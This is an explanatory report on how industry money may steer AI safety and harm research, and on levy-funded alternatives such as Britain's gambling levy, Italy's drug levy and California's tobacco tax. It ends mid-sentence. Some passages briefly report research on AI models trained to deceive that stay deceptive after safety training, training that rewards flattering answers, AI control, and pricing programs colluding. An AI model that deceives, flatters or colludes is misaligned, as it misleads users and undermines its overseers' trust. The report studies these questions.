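Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms, including social media, to study systemic risks such as the spread of harmful misinformation. A platform can no longer refuse an eligible project just because it dislikes the research question. The data can include posts, account details and information about how a platform selects and tests its algorithms. National regulators monitor compliance, and researchers must protect users' privacy.

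Heiss and Freiling cite early findings, from 2024, that many platforms defined eligible researchers and relevant risks too narrowly, rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason, and documented their data poorly. Much of this evidence concerned publicly accessible data, so it is a weaker guide to how requests for internal data will fare. But it shows that a right of access needs deadlines and a regulator willing to enforce them.

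Article 40 also does not automatically cover a stand-alone chatbot, because it applies to very large platforms. A similar law for AI products could give vetted researchers usage records with names removed, but chatbot conversations are often more private than social media posts and harder to make anonymous. Researchers might have to analyse them on a secure, publicly run computer and take away only the results. The law would also need to let researchers request experiments, since usage records alone may not show whether a chatbot makes people lonely or attracts people who are already lonely.

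Until such laws exist, public funders can bargain on researchers' behalf. Before opening a call for proposals, a funder could get companies to promise access for the full length of each grant and to list the only grounds on which they may refuse a request, such as privacy or security. An outside expert could settle disputes. In the election studies, that expert, rather than Meta, would have decided whether a privacy objection was sound. The funder could also publish every refusal, with sensitive details removed, so that the public could see whether a company repeatedly refused studies of its products' harms while approving alignment research.

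## What the published record shows about AI safety priorities

If companies have changed what AI safety researchers study, published papers should reflect it. Several teams have counted those papers by subject and found that research on aligning and testing AI models has grown quickly, while research on what AI products do to people gets much less attention. The industry might well want that pattern, but academic research follows much of it too, and the counts can't establish whether company money caused it.

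### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of company and university research. It starts with 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

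The researchers kept only papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to identify the papers that were really about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and to sort these into eight categories, including alignment, ethics and bias, and privacy and security. For most comparisons, the researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

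Company safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, and both areas grew quickly. Most of this work examines a model before its release. Companies paid less attention to bias than they once had. Throughout the period, they published little on policy or the effects of released products. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for academic papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

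In a separate keyword search for papers on high-risk uses and harms, Strauss and colleagues found 67 among 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 among 3,578 academic papers (6%), after adjusting for authorship. The percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not only those about safety. The table gives the study's counts and the rates calculated from them.

| Subject | Company papers | Academic papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 academic papers |
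|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

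None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with AI systems. Yet Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

### How much commercial motives explain

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts the risk of human extinction first. Based on their data, commercial incentives seem to explain only a small part of the gaps. If the companies had devoted the same share of their papers to these subjects as universities did, they would have published about 93 instead of 67. Even university researchers, who don't sell chatbots, devoted 94% of their papers to other subjects.

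There are larger differences within the totals. Relative to their output, companies published twice as much on accuracy as academics did. They have an obvious reason to, because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. Excluding accuracy, the shares are about 3% for companies and 5% for academics. Academics also devoted nearly three times as large a share of their papers to misinformation and medicine. Commercial motives could plausibly explain these differences, but so could the medical schools at several of the universities.

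Companies and academics devoted almost equal shares of their papers to behaviour, the subject closest to how a company designs its chatbot. This is surprising if companies avoid whatever might embarrass them. But only six company papers covered it, so two or three more would change the comparison. The similar shares could also have different causes. A company may not want to publish what its usage records show, while an academic may want to study those records but have no access to them.

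Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did (16% versus 12%). This is good evidence against the idea that companies neglect safety in general. It is weaker evidence about which safety questions they neglect, because the category includes alignment work that makes a model more helpful and so easier to sell.

#### Weaknesses in the count

The keywords miss relevant papers. The medical search used terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only patients and diagnosis. The behaviour search included "addictive" but not "dependence" or "loneliness". The terms used to identify generative AI papers included "language model" and "GPT" but not "chatbot", so a psychologist's paper on AI companions might have been left out of the sample.

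The keywords also match papers that have little to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, and many of the others may just describe new uses for AI. But these subjects look less neglected as a share of safety research alone, where the study's figures suggest they account for roughly 115 of about 690 papers, or one in six. An appendix also gives smaller totals for all generative AI papers, which would raise the shares to about 5% for companies and 7% for academics but still leave a small gap between them.

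Six rich American universities with strong computing departments do not represent academia. Researchers elsewhere, especially in law, sociology and public health, may study the effects of AI products much more. The six may also have unusually close ties to the companies.

### Academics' ties to technology companies

The academic papers are a useful benchmark only if academics choose their subjects independently of industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the finances of tenure-track computer scientists at the University of Toronto and at three universities that are also in Strauss and colleagues' sample (MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). They searched for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and then added past jobs at those companies and company funding for graduate study.

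| Group | Number in group | Had company grants or awards, among those with known funding | Had any financial tie, among those with known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Critics of the industry often repeat the highest of these figures. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), which compares AI companies with tobacco companies, reported that 97% of ethics faculty had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. It did not mention that this figure excluded 16 of the 49 faculty because the researchers could not find enough information about them. The true figure could be anywhere from 65%, if none of the 16 had such ties, to 98%, if all of them did. Even an internship many years earlier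 counted as a tie, and one paper on ethics or fairness since 2015 was enough to put someone in the ethics group.

Company grants were as common among the ethics group as among AI researchers generally (58% in both), so there is no sign here that companies singled out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the money can affect research even if companies do not intend it to, because academics who need grants will adapt their plans to suit funders. They do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone.

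Academics' ties to companies make the small gap between companies and universities harder to interpret. Commercial motives may matter little, or they may have spread to universities, perhaps through a selection effect. Comparing academics who have company ties with similar academics who don't would help separate these explanations.

Companies' presence in research has probably grown since then, though not on every measure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. Overall, 28% had at least one author affiliated with a company, and by 2024 the share was more than a third. However, Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledged company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Both findings could be right if companies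 increasingly write papers with academics instead of giving them grants.

### What safety research companies prefer

"Alignment" covers many kinds of work, some much more useful to a company than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The study covered only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, so it cannot show whether companies neglect everyday harms to users.

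Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback. In the best-known method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Another 19 papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Ten covered robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unusual situations, and nine covered tests for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 covered five other subjects.

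Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on all three. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult customers. The researchers expected three subjects to progress slowly unless governments, charities or academics supported them:

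- **Model organisms of misalignment** (one paper) are simple models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can test whether safety methods work on them.
- **Multi-agent safety** (no papers) deals with what happens when AI systems interact, for example when pricing programs learn to keep prices high together.
- **Safety by design** (two papers) looks for ways to build AI with stronger guarantees than today's methods allow.

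The count was incomplete. In the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. One of the study's authors replied that neither of their two search methods had found them, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. The missing papers would have made the companies' work look even more concentrated on a few popular subjects. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, objected to counting papers at all, because one important paper can matter more than dozens of minor ones.

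The study found no company papers on AI control, the containment of models that try to cause harm. A reader also asked why, given this, the study had not listed control as a subject likely to progress slowly. A year later, control was part of the Alignment Project's research agenda. A subject that companies have not published on can therefore attract public money quite quickly, at least when well-connected researchers support it.

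### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the most recent large count, covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, or nearly 1,300 papers, in 2025 and overtook research on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers across all years, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

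The contrast between 11% and 78% partly reflects how Silva defined the categories. A language model had to assign each paper to exactly one category. It counted a paper as ethics if it dealt mainly with harms to people and groups, and as safety if it dealt mainly with highly capable systems that might be misaligned, misused or beyond control. Under those definitions, a study of how a chatbot harms its users would usually count as ethics. The growth of safety research is much stronger evidence of a shift than this contrast, because the same definitions applied every year.

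In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found a more even split. Of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 2,874 were about safety, 2,959 about ethics and 609 about both. The count combined all years from 2020 and left out the 2025 meetings of two of the largest conferences, so it gives less weight to the recent surge in safety research. About 83% of co-author links were between people in the same camp. A public funder that recruits reviewers through one camp's contacts may therefore hear little about what the other camp considers neglected.

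### Neglected harms to users and the public

People disagree about what safety research has left out as it has grown. Silva and Strauss et al. think researchers neglect harms that AI products already cause. They argue that these harms often fall on people who never chose to use AI, and that only research on real products can reveal them. Silva cites two problems that research on whether a model might escape human control could not have found: a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and face-analysis software that made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

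Silva also traces the neglect to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. These set thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or stop, mostly for loss of control and for help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. Developers build tests to fit the frameworks, and the tests affect which research attracts money and gets published. If that is right, a company can influence academics' research agenda just by announcing which dangers it will measure.

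Strauss and colleagues argue that a focus on dangerous models suits companies because it draws attention away from their business decisions. For example, Meta let its chatbots engage in explicit romantic role-play even after the lawsuits against Character.AI.

This view relies on the doubtful assumption that safety research grew at the expense of research on present harms. The ten conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of papers on a subject could grow even as its share fell. Many of the new safety researchers might otherwise have worked on making AI more powerful, rather than on ethics.

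### Neglected research that could justify slowing AI

Others worry more that companies avoid research that could lead governments to slow or stop AI development. Delaney and colleagues give the clearest example when they discuss model organisms. A convincing demonstration that models can learn to deceive would strengthen the case for regulation. It could also make a company easier to sue, because a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew its product might be unsafe.

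*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* is an essay on a forum for effective altruists. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It argues that when governments do not require safety measures, only cautious companies adopt them, which slows those companies down. Reckless companies skip the measures, take the lead, and end up with the most powerful AI. On this view, research and advocacy on regulation are neglected, and without them technical safety research could do more harm than good.

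That argument depends on safety measures slowing a company down. But training on human feedback made models more useful, which gave even careless companies a reason to adopt it. The essay's reasoning applies better to measures that take time or money and bring no commercial benefit, such as long tests before release.

Companies sometimes publish research that makes their own technology look dangerous. In a 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, models trained to deceive generally remained deceptive after safety training. Anthropic researchers also found that the human ratings used in training can reward a flattering answer over a correct one, an awkward result for a company that relies on them. A reader of the study by Delaney and colleagues added that model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, could equally help companies.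 If researchers struggled to produce a deceptive model, that would suggest alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation.

Research on slowing AI also exists. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites papers from late 2026 on how to pace AI development when nobody knows how fast safety research will advance, and on how countries could verify an agreement to hold back. These papers show that researchers can work on the subject, but they are too few to show that it gets enough attention.

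These two views of what is neglected would lead a public funder to spend its money differently. Someone worried about present harms may see experiments with deceptive models as part of the speculative work that already gets too much money, while someone who wants to slow AI may see them as the evidence governments lack. Both would agree that companies have enough reason to pay for work on human feedback themselves. Counting papers cannot settle their other disagreements, which are partly about which harms matter most.

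### Questions that may be neglected

The table includes questions from both sides and values questions that fit neither. A low count is a reason for a funder to look more closely at a question, but not proof that it deserves more money.

| Question | Evidence of neglect | Possible causes besides company interest |
|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots make people dependent or exploit their attachment? | Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or relationships | Researchers lack usage records, and the products are new |
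| Do AI systems in hospitals, hiring and lending treat some groups worse? | Silva found eight safety papers that mention race | Ethics researchers study this separately |
| How well do the filters and moderation in AI products work? | Strauss and colleagues found four papers | Publishing the details could help attackers |
| Can models learn to deceive, and can training remove it? | Delaney and colleagues found one company paper on model organisms | Results from simple models may not apply to advanced ones |
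| What goes wrong when many AI systems interact? | Delaney and colleagues found no company papers | It is hard to say who is responsible or to test rival companies' systems together |
| Can developers build AI that is safe by design? | Delaney and colleagues found two company papers | The work is speculative and may take many years |
| When should governments slow or stop AI development, and how could they check compliance? | Neither Strauss nor Delaney and colleagues counted this separately | Computer scientists may see it as a matter for politics |
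| Whose values should an AI system follow when people disagree, and who decides? | Neither Strauss nor Delaney and colleagues counted this separately | No experiment can settle it |

Company papers are only part of the evidence for neglect, and the counts from Delaney and colleagues can mislead. DeepMind, for example, had a game theory team and had published tests of how AI systems cooperate, but the search did not pick these up as safety papers. Companies also do research they never publish. Strauss and colleagues found that published generative AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company could know a great deal about how its chatbot affects lonely people even if nothing on the subject is public.

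### Other reasons for neglect

#### Philanthropy and personal conviction

Charitable donors can shift a field as much as companies can. Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety research as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing human extinction. They give no figures for the movement's funding, so it is hard to say how much of the growth in safety research its donors paid for. Donors also support the other side, as when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study by Strauss and colleagues. Some of the philanthropists who pay for safety research have also invested in AI companies, which makes it difficult to separate their influence from the industry's.

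Researchers' own beliefs probably matter at least as much as industry funding. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said he considers machines smarter than people a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. A scientist who agrees will choose alignment over fairness whether or not a company offers a grant. Such beliefs may also explain some of what companies do. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left such values out of their predictions because it was unclear how they would affect the choice of subjects, and because companies may care more about profit as the stakes rise.

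If AI companies mostly hire and support people who already worry about extinction, belief and money can also reinforce each other, as they did in research on heart drugs.

#### Difficulty and lack of data

Some subjects are easier to study than others. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as a score on a standard set of questions. A researcher can run such a test on a new model in an afternoon. A study of whether a chatbot makes people lonelier needs volunteers, months of follow-up and an ethics review, and the company may replace the model before the study ends. A quick test of heart drugs became common for a similar reason.

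Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers that ethics research often recommends "justice" or "inclusivity" without specifying what to change in a model. That helps explain why technical conferences publish less ethics research, but it is a poor reason for a public funder to ignore the subject, because the research can help a regulator or a hospital even if it doesn't tell a programmer what to change.

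Safety by design is neglected mainly because it is hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long promoted theoretical work of this kind, moved away from it after losing confidence that it would produce results in time. Companies have little reason to invest in it because their existing methods keep improving. But Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, much more than the Alignment Project has raised. Public money can therefore support a subject that companies neglect, as long as officials believe in it.

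Lack of usage data probably explains much of the shortage of work on dependence and persuasion, but it is hard to separate from company influence. If an academic drops a study because a company won't share its records, the company's decision has stopped the research, but counts of industry funding don't include it.

#### How much each cause explains

No single cause explains the whole record. Commercial motives best explain why companies write so much about accuracy and human feedback, and may explain why they write less than academics about misinformation. Conviction and philanthropy better explain the rapid growth of research on catastrophic risks, some of which gives governments reasons to regulate. Companies and universities may both publish so little on how chatbots affect their users because the research is difficult and data are missing. Companies may still influence public funders,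 but a funder with few studies of these effects in its portfolio could not assume that industry was responsible.

In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest call on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. Their advice does not depend on why the gaps exist, but the cause matters more when a funder has to choose a remedy. Barring companies from a programme will not produce more research on dependence if the obstacle is a lack of data, and a new source of data will not help if applicants believe reviewers want only technical work.

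### The missing study

The best way to find out whether company money changes a public programme would be to compare its topics before and after the money arrives, and to do the same for a similar programme that stays fully public. Topics also change for other reasons, such as the rising popularity of chatbots, changes of government and the growth of safety research everywhere, so without the second programme, researchers could wrongly attribute a change to the company.

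Suppose that 30% of a programme's grants go to studies of harm to users, and that this falls to 20% after a company joins. In the fully public programme, the share falls from 28% to 24% over the same period. The estimated effect of the company money is

(20 − 30) − (24 − 28) = −6 percentage points

The fully public programme lost four points without any company money, so only six of the ten points lost by the other programme can be attributed to that money. This is valid only if the two programmes would otherwise have changed in the same way, which researchers could check by seeing whether both had followed similar trends for several years beforehand.

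Neither of the public AI programmes described earlier can supply this evidence. Amazon was part of NSF's fairness programme from its first call, so there is no earlier period to compare. The Alignment Project also had company backers from the start. OpenAI joined later, but there has been no second round to compare with the first.

Small samples would also be a problem. In a programme with 60 grants, six percentage points is about four projects, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Researchers would need to combine several programmes or include applications, which are far more numerous than grants. Applications would also help show at which stage a change occurred. If fewer people applied to study harm to users, the call or the sponsor's name probably put them off. If they applied as often as before but won fewer grants, the cause would be the selection process.

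Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing individual academics' work before and after they become affiliated with a company. For a public programme, the best comparison would be of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners later moved away from subjects that might hurt the sponsor and the others did not, the grant would be a likely cause. Because the two groups would have had similar scores, the comparison would largely answer the objection that companies pick people who already agree with them.

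Public records are too incomplete for such work. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs for their study of social media research, they found that published acknowledgements and award lists had captured only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors. A study based on those sources would misclassify many company-funded academics as independent and so underestimate the effect of the money. Funders have better information, including review scores and rejected applications, and could share it confidentially with outside researchers.

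A funder that expects to take company money could prepare for the study by keeping every application and every draft of its calls, and by asking outsiders to agree on the subject categories before the company joins. The people sorting the applications should not know which year or programme each one came from. Even a clear result would not prove capture, because that also requires evidence that the company pushed for the change. The drafts might show who asked for what.

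## Levies, independent funds and a mix of funders

A public funder that turns down company money has less to spend, and research into questions that no company wants answered still needs funding. A government can raise the money through a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry that goes to a body the industry does not control. Britain, Italy and California all raise research money this way. Other arrangements balance company money with public money, or draw on enough donors that none can set the agenda alone.

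### Britain's gambling levy

Before 2025, gambling companies in Britain decided how much to give to research on gambling harm, and much of their money reached academics through charities such as GambleAware. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, complained of agenda bias in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025). He said the industry had always been comfortable with studies that traced harm to gamblers' backgrounds or brains, but was less keen on studies of its own advertising and products.

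The levy replaced these voluntary payments in April 2025. Most operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. According to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, the rate is 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1% or 0.2% for most others. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. That is about 0.7% of the British market's latest annual yield, which Dawson (2026) reports as £17.46 billion in *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*.

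Half the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Ministers set this split, but the bodies in charge of each strand choose what to fund, as Peacock (2025) explained in *Gambling*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. For research, these bodies are mainly UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and, for a smaller share, the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry. They had £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*.

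The levy took control of the money away from gambling companies, but UKRI's first calls for proposals came close to giving them influence over the research again. UKRI's *Gambling harms research and innovation partnerships (Grant)* described partnerships with groups outside universities, including industry, as "essential", and encouraged people from industry to help lead projects. Companies that paid the levy could not host a grant, but the call did not stop them from taking part in other ways. Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy* reported that researchers had told the *British Medical Journal* these policies would not protect research from industry influence. Prochaska said the themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry".

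There is no public evidence that the gambling industry wrote them. UKRI said that its definition of industry covered every sector and that it had never required anyone to work with gambling companies. Public funders in Britain routinely encourage industry partners, so officials may simply have used their normal terms for an unusual subject. Some of the themes, such as targeted advertising and the design of gambling algorithms, would not have pleased the industry.

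UKRI revised the details of one call seven times in under two months. Its current rules, set out in *Gambling harms research grants*, are much stricter. Companies that pay the levy cannot receive grants or add their own money to a project, and UKRI does not expect researchers to hold money from those companies alongside a levy grant. It allows contact with the industry only with prior approval and for a limited purpose, such as obtaining data, and the company involved cannot be a co-author.

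Critics of the industry can put pressure on a funder too. *The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025), an opinion blog post, objected that UKRI had changed its terms to suit anti-gambling academics and campaigners, who were themselves competing for the money. Some of them wanted UKRI to go further and exclude anyone GambleAware had recently funded. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that this would rule out nearly every established gambling researcher in the country. A funder that takes over a field from an industry may have to accept researchers with ties to the old funding at first and use the new money to train others.

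By August 2026 the research programme had paid for an evidence centre, 19 partnerships and 32 short reviews of existing evidence. At least four of the reviews on UKRI's list are about how companies behave or how governments might restrict them, covering marketing limits, sports sponsorship, population-wide policies and the commercial causes of harm. Others deal with gamblers' sleep, menstrual cycles and neurodivergence. Nobody has compared this list with what the charities funded before 2025, so we can't tell from it whether the levy has changed the research agenda. Most of the money is still to come, since the partnerships' second phase, with up to £5 million each, was due to start in October 2026.

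### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Drug companies in Italy must pay 5% of their yearly promotional spending into a national fund, and a later change added a further 2%. Part of the fund has paid for independent drug trials since 2005. The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), which also regulates drugs, runs the programme. Its aims, set out in AIFA's *Independent clinical research*, include comparing existing medicines and studying drugs for rare diseases. Companies often avoid both, because a comparison might favour a rival and drugs for rare diseases have few customers.

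AIFA approved 151 studies worth about €78 million in its first three calls, according to *Feasibility and challenges of independent research on drugs* (Bonini, 2010). For those three years it also reserved part of the programme for rare diseases. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed up the 62 rare disease projects that went ahead. By late 2015, researchers had published results from 39 of them (63%). Sixteen of the published studies reached either firm conclusions or a potential breakthrough, including six which found that an accepted treatment did not work as hoped. Traversa and colleagues classified each paper by its own conclusions, which probably makes the results look better than they were.

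A levy can pay for trials that a company selling the more expensive treatment has no reason to run. One such trial compared two versions of factor VIII, a clotting protein that people with severe haemophilia A need. Manufacturers extract one version from donated blood plasma and make the other with genetically modified cells. In the randomised trial of 251 patients, those on the engineered version developed antibodies that block the treatment at nearly twice the rate of those on the plasma version. The plasma version is also at least 30% cheaper. Italy was spending about €200 million a year on factor VIII, four fifths of it on the engineered version, so switching every patient to the plasma version would save roughly €48 million a year. By comparison, AIFA had spent €13.7 million in total on its rare disease projects.

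The money may also have changed how researchers studied rare diseases. About 63% of the levy's projects were randomised trials, compared with 36% of rare disease trials in an American register. But the register covers different years and countries, and AIFA may simply have preferred randomised designs.

Italy's programme failed because it was interrupted. AIFA stopped reserving money for rare diseases after 2007 and launched only three more calls by 2012. It did not finish the last of these until March 2016, when the programme was already on hold. Traversa and colleagues mention scepticism about independent research as one reason, and suspect that officials lost patience because results were so slow to appear. The median study took more than six years from contract to publication. When AIFA issued a new call in October 2016, it excluded reviews of existing research without explaining why,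 according to *Can systematic reviews contribute to regulatory decisions?* (2017). Companies were legally obliged to pay throughout, but the agency did not have to spend the money on research at a steady rate.

AIFA restarted its calls in 2025, first for rare diseases and then for drug-resistant infections and precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances. The rules for the second call (AIFA, 2025) let the agency's board set the budget, which was €20 million, and limited proposals to 13 lines of research. Lead researchers may not have a financial interest in the maker of the drug they test, although a company may pay for the drug. In November, AIFA (2025) announced that researchers had submitted 107 proposals, 75 of them on precision medicine.

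The levy has not reversed the wider trend towards commercial research. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) found that companies sponsored the vast majority of the 969 trials and that the non-commercial share was still shrinking. The 2025 grants came too late to affect those figures much.

### California's tobacco tax

California's levy falls on customers. In 1988 voters approved a tax of 25 cents on each pack of cigarettes and reserved 5% of the proceeds for research on tobacco-related disease. A second vote in 2016 added $2 a pack and greatly increased the research budget. The University of California awards the grants through its Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program (TRDRP), and a committee created by the legislature oversees how the state spends the tax. The programme has invested more than $900 million since 1999, according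 to TRDRP's *Funded Research*, partly to fill gaps left by federal funders.

Its grants cover many questions that a tobacco company would rather avoid. The University of California's *Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program Report to the Legislature* (2025) lists 434 projects over five years. Research on prevention and treatment through social and behavioural methods received 38% of the money, and research on state and local tobacco policy received 10%, or almost $35 million. In one study, researchers in San Diego found that people could easily buy banned flavoured products online without a proper age check. The tobacco industry's research centre, by contrast, paid for peer-reviewed work on carpet fumes and office plants.

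California reserved tobacco tax money by law for anti-smoking education and research, but by 1996 its governor and legislature had diverted $280 million of it to medical services. A state law, reproduced by FindLaw, also records the legislature's intention to choose between the programmes that share the tax and to favour the most successful. Legislators are entitled to make these choices, but this gives tobacco companies a good reason to lobby them.

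The programme's success also reduces its income, because the tax brings in less as Californians smoke less. The research budget fell by a third, from $61.3 million in 2020–21 to $40.9 million in 2024–25. The need for research has not fallen as fast, because the industry has moved into vapes and nicotine pouches, which raise new questions, and the diseases caused by smoking can appear decades after someone starts.

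| Levy | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Recent research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, gambling | Operators, mostly on their yield | UKRI and the Gambling Commission | £22.1 million in 2025–26 |
| Italy, drug promotion | Drug companies, on promotional spending | The medicines agency | About €38 million in two 2025 calls |
| California, tobacco | Smokers, through a tax on each pack | The University of California | $40.9 million in 2024–25 |

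### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute to study pollution from vehicles. Each side distrusted research that the other had paid for, so they agreed to share the cost. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes this as "balanced funding" from the EPA and the worldwide motor industry, with other organisations supporting particular projects.

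The institute uses two committees to separate its sponsors from the science. One, made up of outside scientists, plans the research and selects the teams. The other, which had no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results, including unfavourable ones, alongside the second committee's commentary. Having a separate review committee is unusual, and it is a safeguard because the people who chose a project may not want to admit that it went badly.

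The institute faced its hardest test after 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles in the air. The agency relied heavily on two studies that linked the particles to early death, one of about 8,000 adults in six American cities and one of more than 500,000 adults across the country. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard, which had run the six-city study, asked the institute to arrange an independent check.

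A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa obtained the data from both studies, audited them and tried many other methods of analysis. In the original six-city study, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjustment for smoking and other factors. Krewski's team put it at 28%. For the larger study, the original figure was 17% and the new one was 18%. The team also found that the link was weaker among better-educated people, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths too. Some of the industries that had demanded the data did not welcome the result, but they could hardly dismiss the institute, because carmakers had helped to fund it.

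Critics have also faulted the institute's caution, because delay can benefit polluters. In 1999 one of its panels judged the available studies of railway workers unsuitable for calculating how much diesel exhaust raises the public's risk of lung cancer. In 2015 another panel decided that newer studies of miners and lorry drivers were good enough. Both judgements may have been correct, but a regulator that waited for the second would have delayed action by 16 years.

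Balanced funding is better at preventing outcome bias than agenda bias. The reanalysis tested a finding that other researchers had already published, and both sponsors wanted to know if it was right. They would be less likely to fund research on a question that could hurt them both. The balance also depends on both sponsors staying. The EPA is contributing to the institute's research plan for 2025–2030, according to the grants database HigherGov, but a government that disliked the institute's findings could end that contribution and leave carmakers as the dominant funder.

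A similar institute for AI could check companies' safety claims using confidential test results and usage records. Companies might trust it with data they would refuse to give a critic. It would be less suited to deciding which AI products deserve study.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Nobody publishes a complete account of spending on AI safety. Companies rarely say how much they spend on their own safety research, and some work, such as making a model more reliable, could be classed as either safety or product development. The sums announced for outside researchers give a rough sense of scale.

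| Source of money | Programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Advanced Research and Invention Agency's programme on mathematical guarantees | £59 million |
| Governments, companies and charities | Alignment Project | More than £27 million |
| US government and philanthropy | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million |
| Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million |
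| Foundation that owns part of an AI company | OpenAI Foundation's first commitment, covering health as well as AI risks | $25 billion |

These programmes cover different periods, so the figures do not add up to an annual total, but they do show how concentrated the money is. A single call from one philanthropy was about as large as the whole Alignment Project, which needed a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Just 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment would be $250 million, more than any other programme in the table, if it went to AI safety research.

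Economists have a simple way to measure concentration, which also works for funders. If each funder's share of the money is *s*, the effective number of funders is

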